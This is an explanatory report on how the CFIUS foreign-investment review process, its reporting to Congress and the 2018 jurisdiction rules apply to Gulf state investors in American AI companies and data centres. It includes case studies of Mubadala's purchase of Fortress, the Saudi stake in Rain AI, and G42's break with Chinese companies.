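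CFIUS can, however, skip the investigation if the Treasury secretary and the head of the lead agency, the department with main responsibility for the case, jointly determine that the deal will not impair national security. They can delegate this decision only to their deputies. CFIUS could therefore approve a deal like DP World's without a full investigation, but two senior officials would have to take responsibility for it.

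### What Congress receives about each deal

The act also created most of CFIUS's current reporting duties, which are in section 4565 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. These duties begin when CFIUS finishes with a case. The section does not require CFIUS to tell Congress that an open case exists.

Investors can file either a notice or a declaration with CFIUS. A notice is a full filing, which leads to a review of up to 45 days and, if necessary, an investigation that normally lasts up to 45 more. A declaration is a short form, generally no longer than five pages, and CFIUS has 30 days to respond.

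If CFIUS clears a full filing after the first review, it must send a certified notice to certain members of Congress. If it clears the deal after an investigation, it must send them a certified report as soon as practicable. In both documents, CFIUS describes what it did and which legal category the deal falls into. It also certifies that officials fully considered all the relevant security factors and that no national security concern remains unresolved. The 2007 Act required a secretary or deputy secretary to certify any deal that went to investigation, but Congress has since allowed an assistant secretary to do so.

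CFIUS originally had to send Congress a certified notice only after completing a review, and its assessment of a declaration, the short-form filing, is not legally a review. In January 2021 Congress amended the statute, so CFIUS must now also send a certified notice when it clears a deal based on a declaration.

The certified documents go to:

- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the Speaker and minority leader of the House
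- the chair and ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee
- the chair and ranking member of any committee that oversees the lead agency
- for deals involving critical infrastructure, the senators and the House member who represent the American company's principal place of business

The last of these rules works poorly for data centres. If CFIUS treated a data-centre company as critical infrastructure, the members of Congress who represent the area where it has its head office would receive the notice, but those who represent the towns where it was building might not.

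CFIUS may also combine its notices and reports into one document a month, so congressional leaders may first hear of a deal several weeks after the approval, when the companies may already have completed it. For some deals they receive no certified document at all:

| What happens to the deal | What CFIUS or the president must tell Congress about it |
|---|---|
| CFIUS clears it on either form | A certified notice, or a certified report if there was an investigation |
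| CFIUS sends it to the president | No certified report, but the president must publicly announce a decision within 15 days |
| The investors withdraw a full filing and abandon the deal | An entry in the annual report |
| CFIUS cannot reach a conclusion on the short form | Only a number in the annual report, unless the investors then make a full filing |
| Nobody files it and CFIUS does not open a case | Nothing |

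Congress therefore promptly receives a document about each deal that CFIUS considers safe, but it may wait a year or more to learn of one that investors dropped because of security objections. The certificate must state that a deal raises no unresolved concerns, so officials cannot issue one for a deal that failed because of them. Short-form cases that end without a conclusion are a smaller gap. Those investors can usually go ahead, but without the protection from later review that a clearance would give them.

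The director of national intelligence must analyse any threat that a deal poses and identify gaps in what the agencies know. Once CFIUS has finished with the case, it gives this analysis to the intelligence committees of both houses. The analysis is probably the most useful document that Congress gets, because it has to discuss the danger, whereas a certificate can simply state that officials considered it.

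A new deal by a frequent investor may not require a new threat analysis. If the Director of National Intelligence has, within the previous 12 months, analysed every foreign party to the deal, the director can instead give CFIUS "basic information" about the threat, which CFIUS has no duty to pass on to Congress. A fund that invests as often as MGX could fall under this rule. The intelligence committees might then have to rely on an earlier analysis of the fund's investment in a different company.

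### Briefings and secrecy

Any member entitled to certified documents can request a briefing on a deal that CFIUS has finished with, or on whether the investors are complying with its conditions. CFIUS must provide the briefing promptly, and staff with security clearances can attend. An ordinary member of the Senate Banking Committee has no such right, although that committee oversees CFIUS.

The right does not cover open cases either. The law allows CFIUS to share information about them with Congress, but CFIUS can decline, so the 2007 Act only partly fixed the problem members complained of in 2006.

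CFIUS may not make investors' filings public, and the same limits bind members of Congress and their staff. CFIUS can give a committee business information that identifies a company only if the committee promises confidentiality or the company consents. A senator might learn from a filing that a foreign fund would gain access to an AI developer's unpublished technical work, but could not lawfully release the filing. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, though their own chamber could still discipline them.

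There is a good case for this secrecy. Most filings are voluntary, and they can contain trade secrets and the terms of unfinished deals. If companies expected leaks, fewer would file, and CFIUS would know less. But secrecy also makes it harder to fight a deal through publicity, which worked against DP World.

Congress has a stronger position on arms sales. The president must normally notify it 30 days before going ahead with a large sale to a country such as the UAE, and members can use that time to try to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019 with three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress therefore can't reliably stop a sale, but members can usually debate it before it is final. The law on CFIUS gives them no advance notice and no special procedure for a vote. It requires no notice at all of investments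 outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, which depends mainly on tests that Congress set in 2018.

### The annual report for 2025

By the end of July each year, the Treasury must also report to the chair and ranking member of the responsible committee in each house. For each full filing, the report must give basic information about every party and the outcome of the case. *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the public gets an unclassified version without the names. CFIUS (2026) announced the edition covering 2025 on 7 August 2026.

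CFIUS examined 347 filings that year, of which 207 were full notices and 140 were short-form declarations. The four Gulf states with large sovereign funds accounted for these:

| Country | Full filings, 2025 | Short-form filings, 2025 | Full filings, 2023–2025 | Short-form filings, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 61 | 15 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Qatar | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
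| Kuwait | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only China, with 92, and Japan, with 62, had more full filings than the UAE over the three years. These figures overstate the number of deals, because a deal counts twice if the investor withdraws the notice and files again, and a deal with buyers from two countries appears under both. But the UAE also ranked among the top three countries in 2025 when CFIUS counted each deal only once. Emirati investors therefore do submit many deals for review, and CFIUS did not excuse any state-backed investor from a mandatory filing in 2025.

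The public report gives outcomes only for all countries together. CFIUS adopted conditions or other protective measures for 25 of the full filings, but cleared only 15 of those deals. Each was cleared under a mitigation agreement, in which the investors accept terms meant to reduce a security risk. Most of the other measures applied to deals that investors were abandoning or the president had prohibited, or lasted only during a review. Investors abandoned seven deals over security concerns, either because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they refused the ones it proposed. Of the short-form filings, CFIUS cleared 92, requested a full filing for 36 and could not reach a conclusion on 11.

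The report names none of these deals, and the public tables do not show how many of the seven failures, if any, involved Emirati investors. The breakdown by industry lists six full filings in 2025 for companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, a category that would include many data centres, but it does not match them to countries. Of the UAE's 61 full filings over three years, 42 were in "Finance, Information, and Services", a group broad enough to include both software and property.

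A separate chapter of the public report, on countries that boycott Israel, puts the known value of Saudi acquisitions at $58.53 billion. Two video-game deals announced in 2025 would explain nearly all of it: a $55 billion buyout of Electronic Arts by PIF and its partners, and the $3.5 billion purchase of Niantic's games business by a company that PIF owns. The total therefore probably includes very little AI investment. The chapter leaves out the UAE, which ended its boycott in 2020, so the report gives no dollar figure for Emirati investment.

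CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed, using sources such as press reports, commercial databases, tips from the public and information from Congress. A member of Congress may therefore alert CFIUS to a deal. In 2025 officials found thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. When an inquiry ends without a filing, CFIUS does not have to send Congress a certified notice, and the public sees only the total.

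The 2018 law required the Treasury to testify each year to two congressional committees on CFIUS's resources and activities, including its search for unfiled deals, which gave members a regular chance to ask about that search. Congress set the requirement to expire in August 2025.

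## The 2018 law: which stakes in AI companies and data centres can be reviewed

Before 2018, CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign investor control of an American business. If a foreign fund bought a tenth of a chip designer and took one board seat, CFIUS usually could not review the deal, even if the seat let the fund see secret designs. In August 2018, Congress extended CFIUS's power to some smaller stakes and some purchases of land through the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*, part of the annual defence bill. The Treasury's detailed rules, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (Federal Register, 2020), took effect on 13 February 2020.

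CFIUS can review a deal only if it is a "covered transaction". Whether a Gulf investment qualifies depends on who the investor is, what rights it gets, what the company does and sometimes where its land is. Most investors in covered transactions can choose whether to file.

### Who counts as foreign

CFIUS has power over foreign nationals, governments and companies, and over any company they control. MGX therefore couldn't avoid review by investing through a Delaware subsidiary.

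Whether an investment fund counts as foreign depends less on where it is registered than on where its manager directs its investments, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb calls a "nerve center" test. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run from New York by Americans may count as American, while a fund that MGX runs from Abu Dhabi would normally count as foreign even if some of its investors were American.

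Some of the rules may not apply to investors from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). No Gulf state is on that list.

### How a small stake can amount to control

Control means the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. The rules set no minimum percentage. eCFR's *Control*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, includes these examples:

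| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Does the investor have control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Two standard minority protections and a binding agreement to stay passive | No |

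The standard protections include the power to stop a company from selling all its assets and the right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones, so that the investor's stake doesn't shrink. Investors in start-ups often ask for such terms. A Gulf fund could therefore own a valuable part of an AI developer and hold these protections without having control.

CFIUS can also consider several investors together. Five foreign investors who own half of a company between them control it only if they have agreed, formally or informally, to vote as a block. CFIUS also considers whether the same government controls more than one of the investors, which could matter if MGX and Mubadala each bought a small stake in the same company.

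Some companies and lawyers told the Treasury that this definition was too broad and discouraged investment. The Treasury kept the definition because Congress had not instructed it to adopt a narrower one.

### Smaller stakes in AI developers and data centres

If the investor doesn't gain control, CFIUS can normally review its stake only if the company is a "TID US business". The initials stand for technology, infrastructure and data, and the company must do at least one of these things:

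- develop, test or make critical technologies, which are mostly items on American export-control lists
- own, operate, supply or service certain kinds of critical infrastructure that the Treasury has listed
- collect or hold sensitive personal data on Americans

The investor must also gain a board seat, a role in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, or access to important unpublished technical information. An observer's seat or the right to nominate a director is enough for the board condition. Voting ordinary shares doesn't count as a role in decisions. Again, there is no minimum percentage. In an example in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, a 4% stake with a board observer is a covered investment.

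A large AI developer probably qualifies because of the data it holds. The rules cover identifiable information about health, financial hardship and location, among other things, if a company has it on more than a million people. Users of a popular chatbot type in a lot of this information. CFIUS doesn't publish its decisions on individual cases, so no public ruling confirms that chat records count.

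It is less clear whether a developer's models are critical technology. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued a rule adding the weights of some advanced models to its control list. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the decision not to enforce the rule did not formally rescind it, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for two named models, and a week later it exempted some trusted partners for one of them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 law defines critical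 technology mostly by reference to lists, so a letter to one company, which is not an entry on the control list, may not make its models critical technology.

This uncertainty matters because the law defines "technical information" narrowly, as unpublished knowledge about critical infrastructure or knowledge needed to develop or make critical technologies. If a developer qualifies only because it holds personal data, an investor could apparently see its unpublished training methods without triggering a review. A board seat or a say in how the company uses the data would still trigger one.

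Buying controlled chips to train models wouldn't make an AI company a TID business, because the company doesn't develop or make the chips. It would probably become one if it designed its own advanced chips.

Data centres qualify less easily. The Treasury's list of critical infrastructure, reproduced in Proskauer's *Appendix A of 31 CFR 800*, includes data centres that share a site with an undersea cable's landing point. A data-centre business can also qualify by developing critical technology or holding sensitive personal data, according to *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, a guide for developers and investors by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. An inland data centre that rents space and power to an AI company may meet none of these criteria. Its tenants may keep personal data there, but the rules don't count encrypted data that the data-centre company cannot decrypt.

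Data centres would not necessarily count as critical infrastructure for CFIUS just because another agency called them that. The 2018 law states that definitions of critical infrastructure in other laws do not settle the question. A presidential order of May 2025 used a similar label when it directed that AI data centres at Energy Department sites be designated "critical defense facilities".

These limits on review do not apply when the buyer takes control. If a Gulf fund buys an operating American data-centre company outright, CFIUS can review the purchase regardless of what data the company stores.

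### Land near sensitive sites

CFIUS can review some purchases and leases of land even if no business changes hands. The land must be at certain ports or airports, or close enough to a military base or other sensitive government site to raise a security concern. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) sets out the rules for these deals, which generally apply within a mile of a listed site but up to 100 miles from some bases. The foreign buyer or tenant must also gain at least three of four rights over the land: to enter it, to keep others out, to develop it and to put up permanent structures. A company that builds a data centre for itself would normally have all four.

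The closest precedent for a data centre involves a cryptocurrency mine, which also houses many computers and has a large power supply. In 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with mostly Chinese owners, to sell land it was using for a mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming.

CFIUS's power to review land deals depends on a list of sites. In 2022 the Treasury decided that CFIUS could not review a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota, and the Treasury has since added more bases to the list. Land in towns and cities is mostly exempt unless it is very close to a listed site or at a port. The rules apply only when the buyer or tenant is foreign. If an American company owns the land and a Gulf fund has a small passive stake in that company, CFIUS can't use the land rules to review the fund's stake.

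### When investors have to file

Filing is compulsory in two situations, one based on state ownership and the other on critical technology. Deals that are covered only because of the land do not require filing.

The state-ownership rule applies when a foreign investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. The state often holds its share indirectly, through a chain of companies, so CFIUS needs a way to measure it.

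eCFR's *Substantial interest* works through an example. A foreign state owns 75% of Company B, and Company B owns part of Company A, which is the investor. If Company B owns 49% of Company A, CFIUS multiplies the two percentages:

75% × 49% = 36.75%

That is below 49%, so the state-ownership rule doesn't apply. If Company B instead owns 51% of Company A, it is Company A's parent, and CFIUS treats its share as 100%:

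75% × 100% = 75%

An extra 2% of Company A therefore more than doubles the state's official share. The rule exists because a majority owner can usually decide what a company does. It also applies to long chains of ownership. If a state owned 51% of one company, which owned 51% of a second, which owned 51% of a third, CFIUS would count the state's share of the third company as at least 51%, although multiplying the stakes gives about 13%.

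The test is different for funds run by a general partner. A state counts as having a substantial interest in such a fund only if it holds at least 49% of the general partner, regardless of its share of the fund's money.

MGX would probably meet that test. According to Ithildin, the Abu Dhabi government's side owns at least half of the holding company above MGX's fund manager. If the general partner has the same owners, the state's share is above 49%.

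The 25% condition is much harder to meet. A quarter of a developer worth $500 billion would cost $125 billion, more than twice what MGX raised for its main fund. A 25% stake in a data-centre company is more affordable, but many data-centre companies are not TID businesses. The rule that Congress designed for state-owned investors may therefore seldom apply to Gulf states' AI investments.

The critical-technology rule applies to a covered stake of any size, such as 2% with a board seat, if the American company would need government permission to export its critical technology to the investor or to anyone who owns at least 25% of the investor. In one eCFR example, an investing company from a country to which the technology can be exported without a licence must still file because a quarter of its voting shares belong to a national of a country for which a licence is required.

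Most exceptions to the licensing rules do not affect this filing duty, but a few do. A 2026 change in export rules for the UAE made some of those exceptions easier to use, which reduced the filing duty for certain deals, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*.

CFIUS normally uses the date the parties signed a binding agreement to determine whether something was critical technology. If BIS adds an AI model to its control list a week later, the parties don't have to file on that ground, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal.

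Investors must file either the short form or the full notice at least 30 days before completing the deal. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum civil penalty for failing to file at $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

### Gulf money in American-run funds

Under the rules, control of a fund depends on who makes its decisions, not who supplies its money. In an example in the eCFR, two limited partners each hold 49% of a partnership and the general partner holds 2%. If the general partner makes all the important decisions, it alone has control. Two Gulf states could in principle supply 98% of such a fund's capital without controlling it. The state-ownership rule also wouldn't apply to the fund if its general partner were American.

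A limited partner that supplies money and gets no special rights in the companies the fund buys isn't making a covered investment in them. Large investors often want a seat on a fund's advisory committee as well. The 2018 law lets them have one without review, on conditions listed in eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*:

- A general partner or equivalent that is not foreign must have exclusive management of the fund.
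- Neither the committee nor the foreign investor may control the fund's investment decisions, or the manager's decisions about companies in the fund.
- The foreign investor may not be able, on its own, to choose or dismiss the general partner, block its dismissal or set its pay.
- The investor may not receive important unpublished technical information, or gain any of the other rights that would make a direct stake reviewable.

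The fund is also exempt from compulsory filing if it meets similar conditions. But the exemption doesn't cover a limited partner that later gets special access. If a fund manager passed an AI developer's controlled technical information to a Gulf investor, CFIUS could treat that investor's indirect stake as a separate covered investment, and the investor might have to file. If the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, they share control with the general partner.

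MGX can't use the exemption for funds it manages from Abu Dhabi. The exemption is more useful to a Gulf sovereign fund that invests through an American manager and leaves the decisions to that manager.

The exemption makes sense if the manager is independent. Pension funds and foreign states put money into thousands of American companies this way, and reviewing each indirect stake would tie up CFIUS for little benefit. But a manager may want the same state to invest in its next fund, which gives the manager a reason to listen to that state even if the contract gives the state no power. The definition of control includes informal arrangements, so CFIUS could act on evidence that an investor was giving instructions, but it would have a harder time with a manager who guessed what a large investor wanted. CFIUS can demand partnership contracts and side agreements as part of a full filing, but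 an exempt fund may never make one.

### New buildings, loans and facilities abroad

Greenfield investment means building a new facility or business instead of buying an existing one. CFIUS mostly can't review it because the investor isn't acquiring an American business. MGX could set up a new company, buy ordinary farmland far from any listed site and build a data centre there, and CFIUS would normally have nothing to review. This is a large gap for AI because so much of the spending is on new data centres.

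The exception does not override the land rules, and a project can become an American business before it is finished. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind-farm projects in Oregon. Ralls had bought them before the turbines were running, but the project companies already had land rights and contracts to sell power. A foreign fund that buys a half-planned data centre with its permits and grid connection could be in the same position. A joint venture can also be reviewed if an American partner contributes an existing business and the foreign partner could control it.

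President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 called for more authority over greenfield projects, which are investments in new operations, mainly with China in mind. Congress would have to pass a law to give CFIUS general power over such projects. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed them among the possible gaps that concerned some members of Congress.

State legislatures have filled part of this gap, but their measures mostly don't cover Gulf investors. A Florida law that took effect in July 2026 forbids public electric utilities from knowingly supplying very large power users that certain foreign interests own or control. Florida's list of countries of concern includes China and Russia but not Saudi Arabia or the UAE. A Texas bill proposed a broader system, in which a state committee would review takeovers by investors from countries that have no trade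 agreement with the United States. ArentFox Schiff counts at least 28 states with some restriction on foreign ownership of land or critical infrastructure.

CFIUS also cannot review ordinary loans, even when the borrower offers its buildings or shares as security. A Gulf fund could lend most of the money for a data centre and collect interest without review. CFIUS can review a loan if a default is likely to give the lender control, or if the loan works more like a shareholding, for example because the lender gets a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.

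Buying a loan that converts into shares later isn't reviewable by itself, but the deal might be if it also gives the investor a board seat or access to technical information. Otherwise, CFIUS can wait until the loan converts, or act earlier if the conversion is close or within the investor's control. The 2018 law defines investment as acquiring equity, so a contract to rent computing capacity doesn't count as one.

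A data centre in Abu Dhabi or France is usually outside CFIUS's power because it isn't an American business. Even an American owner may not make it one. FindLaw's *U.S. business* reproduces an example in which a foreign company has an American parent and exports to the United States, but has no branch, subsidiary or fixed place of business there. That company doesn't count as an American business. Cleary Gottlieb thought the 2020 rules hinted that CFIUS might claim power over some foreign operations of American companies, so the limit isn't completely settled. For a foreign data centre with American chips, export licences are usually the more important control.

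Congress also let CFIUS review any arrangement designed to get around the law. This rule would probably cover a fund that secretly gave its Gulf investor a veto, but it is harder to apply to a fund that openly chose a structure Congress had exempted.

### The timetable and the conditions

A full filing can take up to 120 days once CFIUS accepts it, according to the timetable that CFIUS publishes:

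| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Review | 45 days |
| Investigation, if needed | 45 days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| Decision by the president, if CFIUS refers the case | 15 days |

Few cases use all of this time. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 67% of covered transactions within the 30 days allowed for a short-form filing or the first 45 days of a full one, according to MLex's *CFIUS annual report says it cleared two-thirds of covered transactions* (2026). These day counts exclude government shutdowns, because the law pauses the deadlines when appropriations lapse.

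Other cases take much longer than 120 days. If time is running out, the parties can ask to withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the clock. Parties withdrew 58 full filings during investigations in 2025, and most of them filed again. Preparing the first filing also takes time. The Treasury plans a faster process for frequent investors it has checked in advance, which it expects to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

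If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws can't deal with, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions. In an AI deal, these might bar the investor from technical information, require the company to have an approved security officer, or restrict who can handle its data. One agency is then responsible for checking that the parties comply. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025.

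The Justice Department secured conditions in 14% of the CFIUS cases it led in fiscal 2025, less than half its average over the previous five years, according to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The law firm points to new priorities at the department, a sharper distinction between trusted and less trusted investors, and perhaps separate new rules on data. The fall could mean that CFIUS is leaving more risks unaddressed, or that it has stopped asking for conditions it never needed.

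Conditions on a deal are also a poor substitute for those Congress attaches to spending. Congress can limit a program because it is too expensive or because members dislike its purpose. The 2018 law limits CFIUS to national security and excludes wider questions of national interest. CFIUS could stop a Gulf investor from reading a developer's technical files, but it couldn't block the investment on the grounds that Congress had never voted for the extra computing power.

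### Unfiled deals and presidential prohibitions

Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can reopen the case only in limited circumstances, such as when the parties gave it false information or seriously broke an agreement. If the parties to a covered transaction chose not to file, CFIUS can open a review years after the deal closed, and the president can order the investor to sell.

CFIUS can ask the parties and others for information about an unfiled deal, and can issue subpoenas if necessary, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Covington reports that officials have kept looking for such deals under the Trump administration, despite its generally friendlier policy on foreign investment. Small deals can be challenged too. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to give up chip operations it had bought from EMCORE for $2.9 million in 2024.

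CFIUS can force a sale only if the original deal was a covered transaction. It can't later review a passive stake or an ordinary loan merely because the American company has become important to national security. It could act if the investor's rights changed, for instance if a passive shareholder gained a board seat at a TID business.

Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions since 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service, and none of the buyers came from the Gulf. Nine were Chinese or had Chinese owners or backers. The other two were Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, and Japan's Nippon Steel. The order against ByteDance, which owns TikTok, never took full effect, and neither did the one against Nippon Steel, which Trump reversed.

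One of the nine, Canyon Bridge, was a California investment firm with money from the Chinese state. Trump stopped it from buying the chip company Lattice in 2017. The president can therefore block a takeover by a fund based in the United States if officials conclude that a foreign government is behind it.

Gulf buyers aren't on the list, but that is weak evidence about how CFIUS treats them. Investors usually accept conditions or give up before a case reaches the president, and CFIUS doesn't name those investors. Even the best-known Gulf case, DP World's, isn't listed because it ended without a presidential order.

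## Scrutiny of Gulf investors' ties to China, 2022 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, CFIUS held up one large Gulf purchase for months and reportedly made a Saudi fund give up a stake in an AI chip company, both without a presidential order. Gulf funds were investing in Chinese companies as well as American ones, and officials worried mainly that technology or data that reached the Gulf might end up in China.

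Some of this worry came from intelligence. In 2022 American agencies reportedly learned that G42 had given Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, software that helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times published the story only in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye's summary, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the transfer may not have broken any law, and it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use the software. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), FDD called for the United States to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE over the story, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed it.

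### The 2023 reviews

Bloomberg's *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties* (2023), citing anonymous sources, reported that by November 2023 the Biden administration was examining more than half a dozen acquisitions by investors that included Mubadala, PIF and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund. Gulf funds had put $2.3 billion into Chinese acquisitions and investments that year, up from about $100 million in 2022. China was still a smaller market for them than the United States, where they had taken part in deals worth more than $23 billion.

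Abu Dhabi's investors got the closest attention because the same few royals decide on national security, foreign policy and investment there. CFIUS asked several Gulf funds for access to their internal books, which might list partners not named in the contract for a single deal. The funds balked at opening their full records to a foreign government. There is no public account of how the dispute ended, or whether any fund handed over some of the records.

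Emirati investors made no full filings in 2021 and six in 2022, then averaged about 20 a year from 2023 to 2025. Part of the increase came from their investing more.

### Mubadala's purchase of Fortress

Fortress Investment Group is a New York asset manager that lends money and invests in property and companies, including American railways. It managed about $48 billion when Mubadala and Fortress's managers agreed to buy 90.01% of it from the Japanese group SoftBank. The deal was announced on 22 May 2023 and completed on 14 May 2024, according to Mubadala's law firm, A&O Shearman (2024). Reuters put the bid at $3 billion in *Mubadala Capital's $3 bln Fortress bid clears key US regulatory hurdle* (2024).

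CFIUS can take at most 120 days to review a single full filing, so the parties either spent months preparing theirs or withdrew it and filed again. Mubadala had planned to own 70% of Fortress. During the review, it discussed passing part of that stake to other investors, including a university, the Brazilian bank BTG Pactual and some American pension funds, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. CFIUS cleared the purchase in May 2024 with none of these investors taking part. In return, Mubadala reportedly agreed to keep Fortress's data and technology in the United States and to give up day-to-day management.

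Fortress (2024) published the final ownership terms. A consortium led by Mubadala's asset-management arm holds 68% of the equity. Fortress's management holds the other 32%, and about 150 employees invested. Management's class of shares lets it appoint most of the board, so the Emirati side can't outvote the managers despite its larger stake. Fortress keeps full autonomy over its investments, staff and operations.

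It is unclear how much of this CFIUS achieved. Fortress had announced its autonomy before the review ended, and the Mubadala side's share fell by only two percentage points. CFIUS's main addition seems to be the restrictions on data and technology, but only the Financial Times' anonymous sources have described them, and neither CFIUS nor the companies have released the text. Congressional leaders presumably received the usual certificate.

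### The Saudi stake in Rain

Rain AI was a Silicon Valley start-up that designed chips to save power by doing AI calculations close to the memory where the data is stored. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in it in 2018. In 2022 Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund that belongs to the investment arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in its $25 million funding round.

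CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to unwind the investment, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023), which again relies on unnamed people. The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, another Silicon Valley investor. Prosperity7 presumably agreed to sell before the case reached the president, since the deal is not among those that presidents have prohibited. The price, the size of the stake and the rights attached to it are not public. It is also not known whether the investors had filed with CFIUS or officials found the deal themselves.

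The Information reported that Rain later failed to find a buyer and all but closed, and that OpenAI bought some of its patents. The forced sale may have had little to do with Rain's decline. OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter in 2019 to buy $51 million of Rain's chips, but the order depended on a successful trial and never came.

CFIUS approved a $3 billion takeover with conditions but rejected an investor's share of a $25 million funding round, most likely because of the technology involved. An asset manager can keep its data from its owner and operate as before, but a chip start-up has little of value except its unpublished designs, and a lead investor usually expects to learn about them.

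### Licences for AI chips

The Commerce Department controlled the supply of American chips to Gulf data centres. Freifeld reports in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* that American exporters have needed a licence since October 2023 to ship advanced AI chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The government had already banned sales of such chips to China and feared Chinese companies would get them through the Gulf.

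The exporter applies to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions on who uses the chips and for what. Licensing gives the executive branch more lasting control than a CFIUS review does, because a customer who wants more chips the next year needs another approval. A Chinese company could use the chips remotely by renting computing time in Abu Dhabi, so the conditions have to cover the data centre's customers as well as its physical security.

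The UAE disliked its place in this system, in which the Commerce Department grouped it with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after American researchers visited in late 2024, quotes an Emirati official who complained to them about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".

### G42's break with Chinese companies

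G42 had more to lose from the licence rule than any other Gulf company. It used Huawei equipment in its data centres, and its $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, had bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023).

American officials first pressed G42 in private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the company's Chinese links with Sheikh Tahnoon, the New York Times reported in November 2023 (summarised in The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*). The CIA also sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi that year to judge whether G42 could be trusted. He became a channel through which Emirati officials learned what changes American officials wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation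 retold in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

In December 2023 G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained that the company could not work with both sides (Confino 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*).

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote to ask Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. His letter cited documents that he said tied Xiao to companies supporting the Chinese military (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He asked for a written explanation by 2 February for any company that Raimondo decided not to list. G42 denied the allegations.

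Gallagher had no power to list anyone himself, and the department did not list G42. In February, however, Xiao told reporters that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

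The sale looked less impressive by July, when Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that Lunate was taking over the management of 42XFund, which still held stakes in units of ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Lunate, like G42, was part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. The same report mentions a secret 2023 deal in which G42 promised the Biden administration that it would turn away from China. Nobody has published that deal, so outsiders can't tell whether moving the assets to a sister company broke it.

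### Microsoft's investment and its assurances

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's cloud. The Commerce Department helped broker the deal, according to The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024). Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, later called the deal a positive development because it put Microsoft in Huawei's place.

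CFIUS had nothing to review, because an American company was buying into an Emirati one. A contract between Microsoft and G42 took the place of a review. Microsoft (2024) called it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement and said it was binding and gave assurances to both the American and Emirati governments. Despite the name, the two governments signed no agreement with each other about the technology, though they were consulted.

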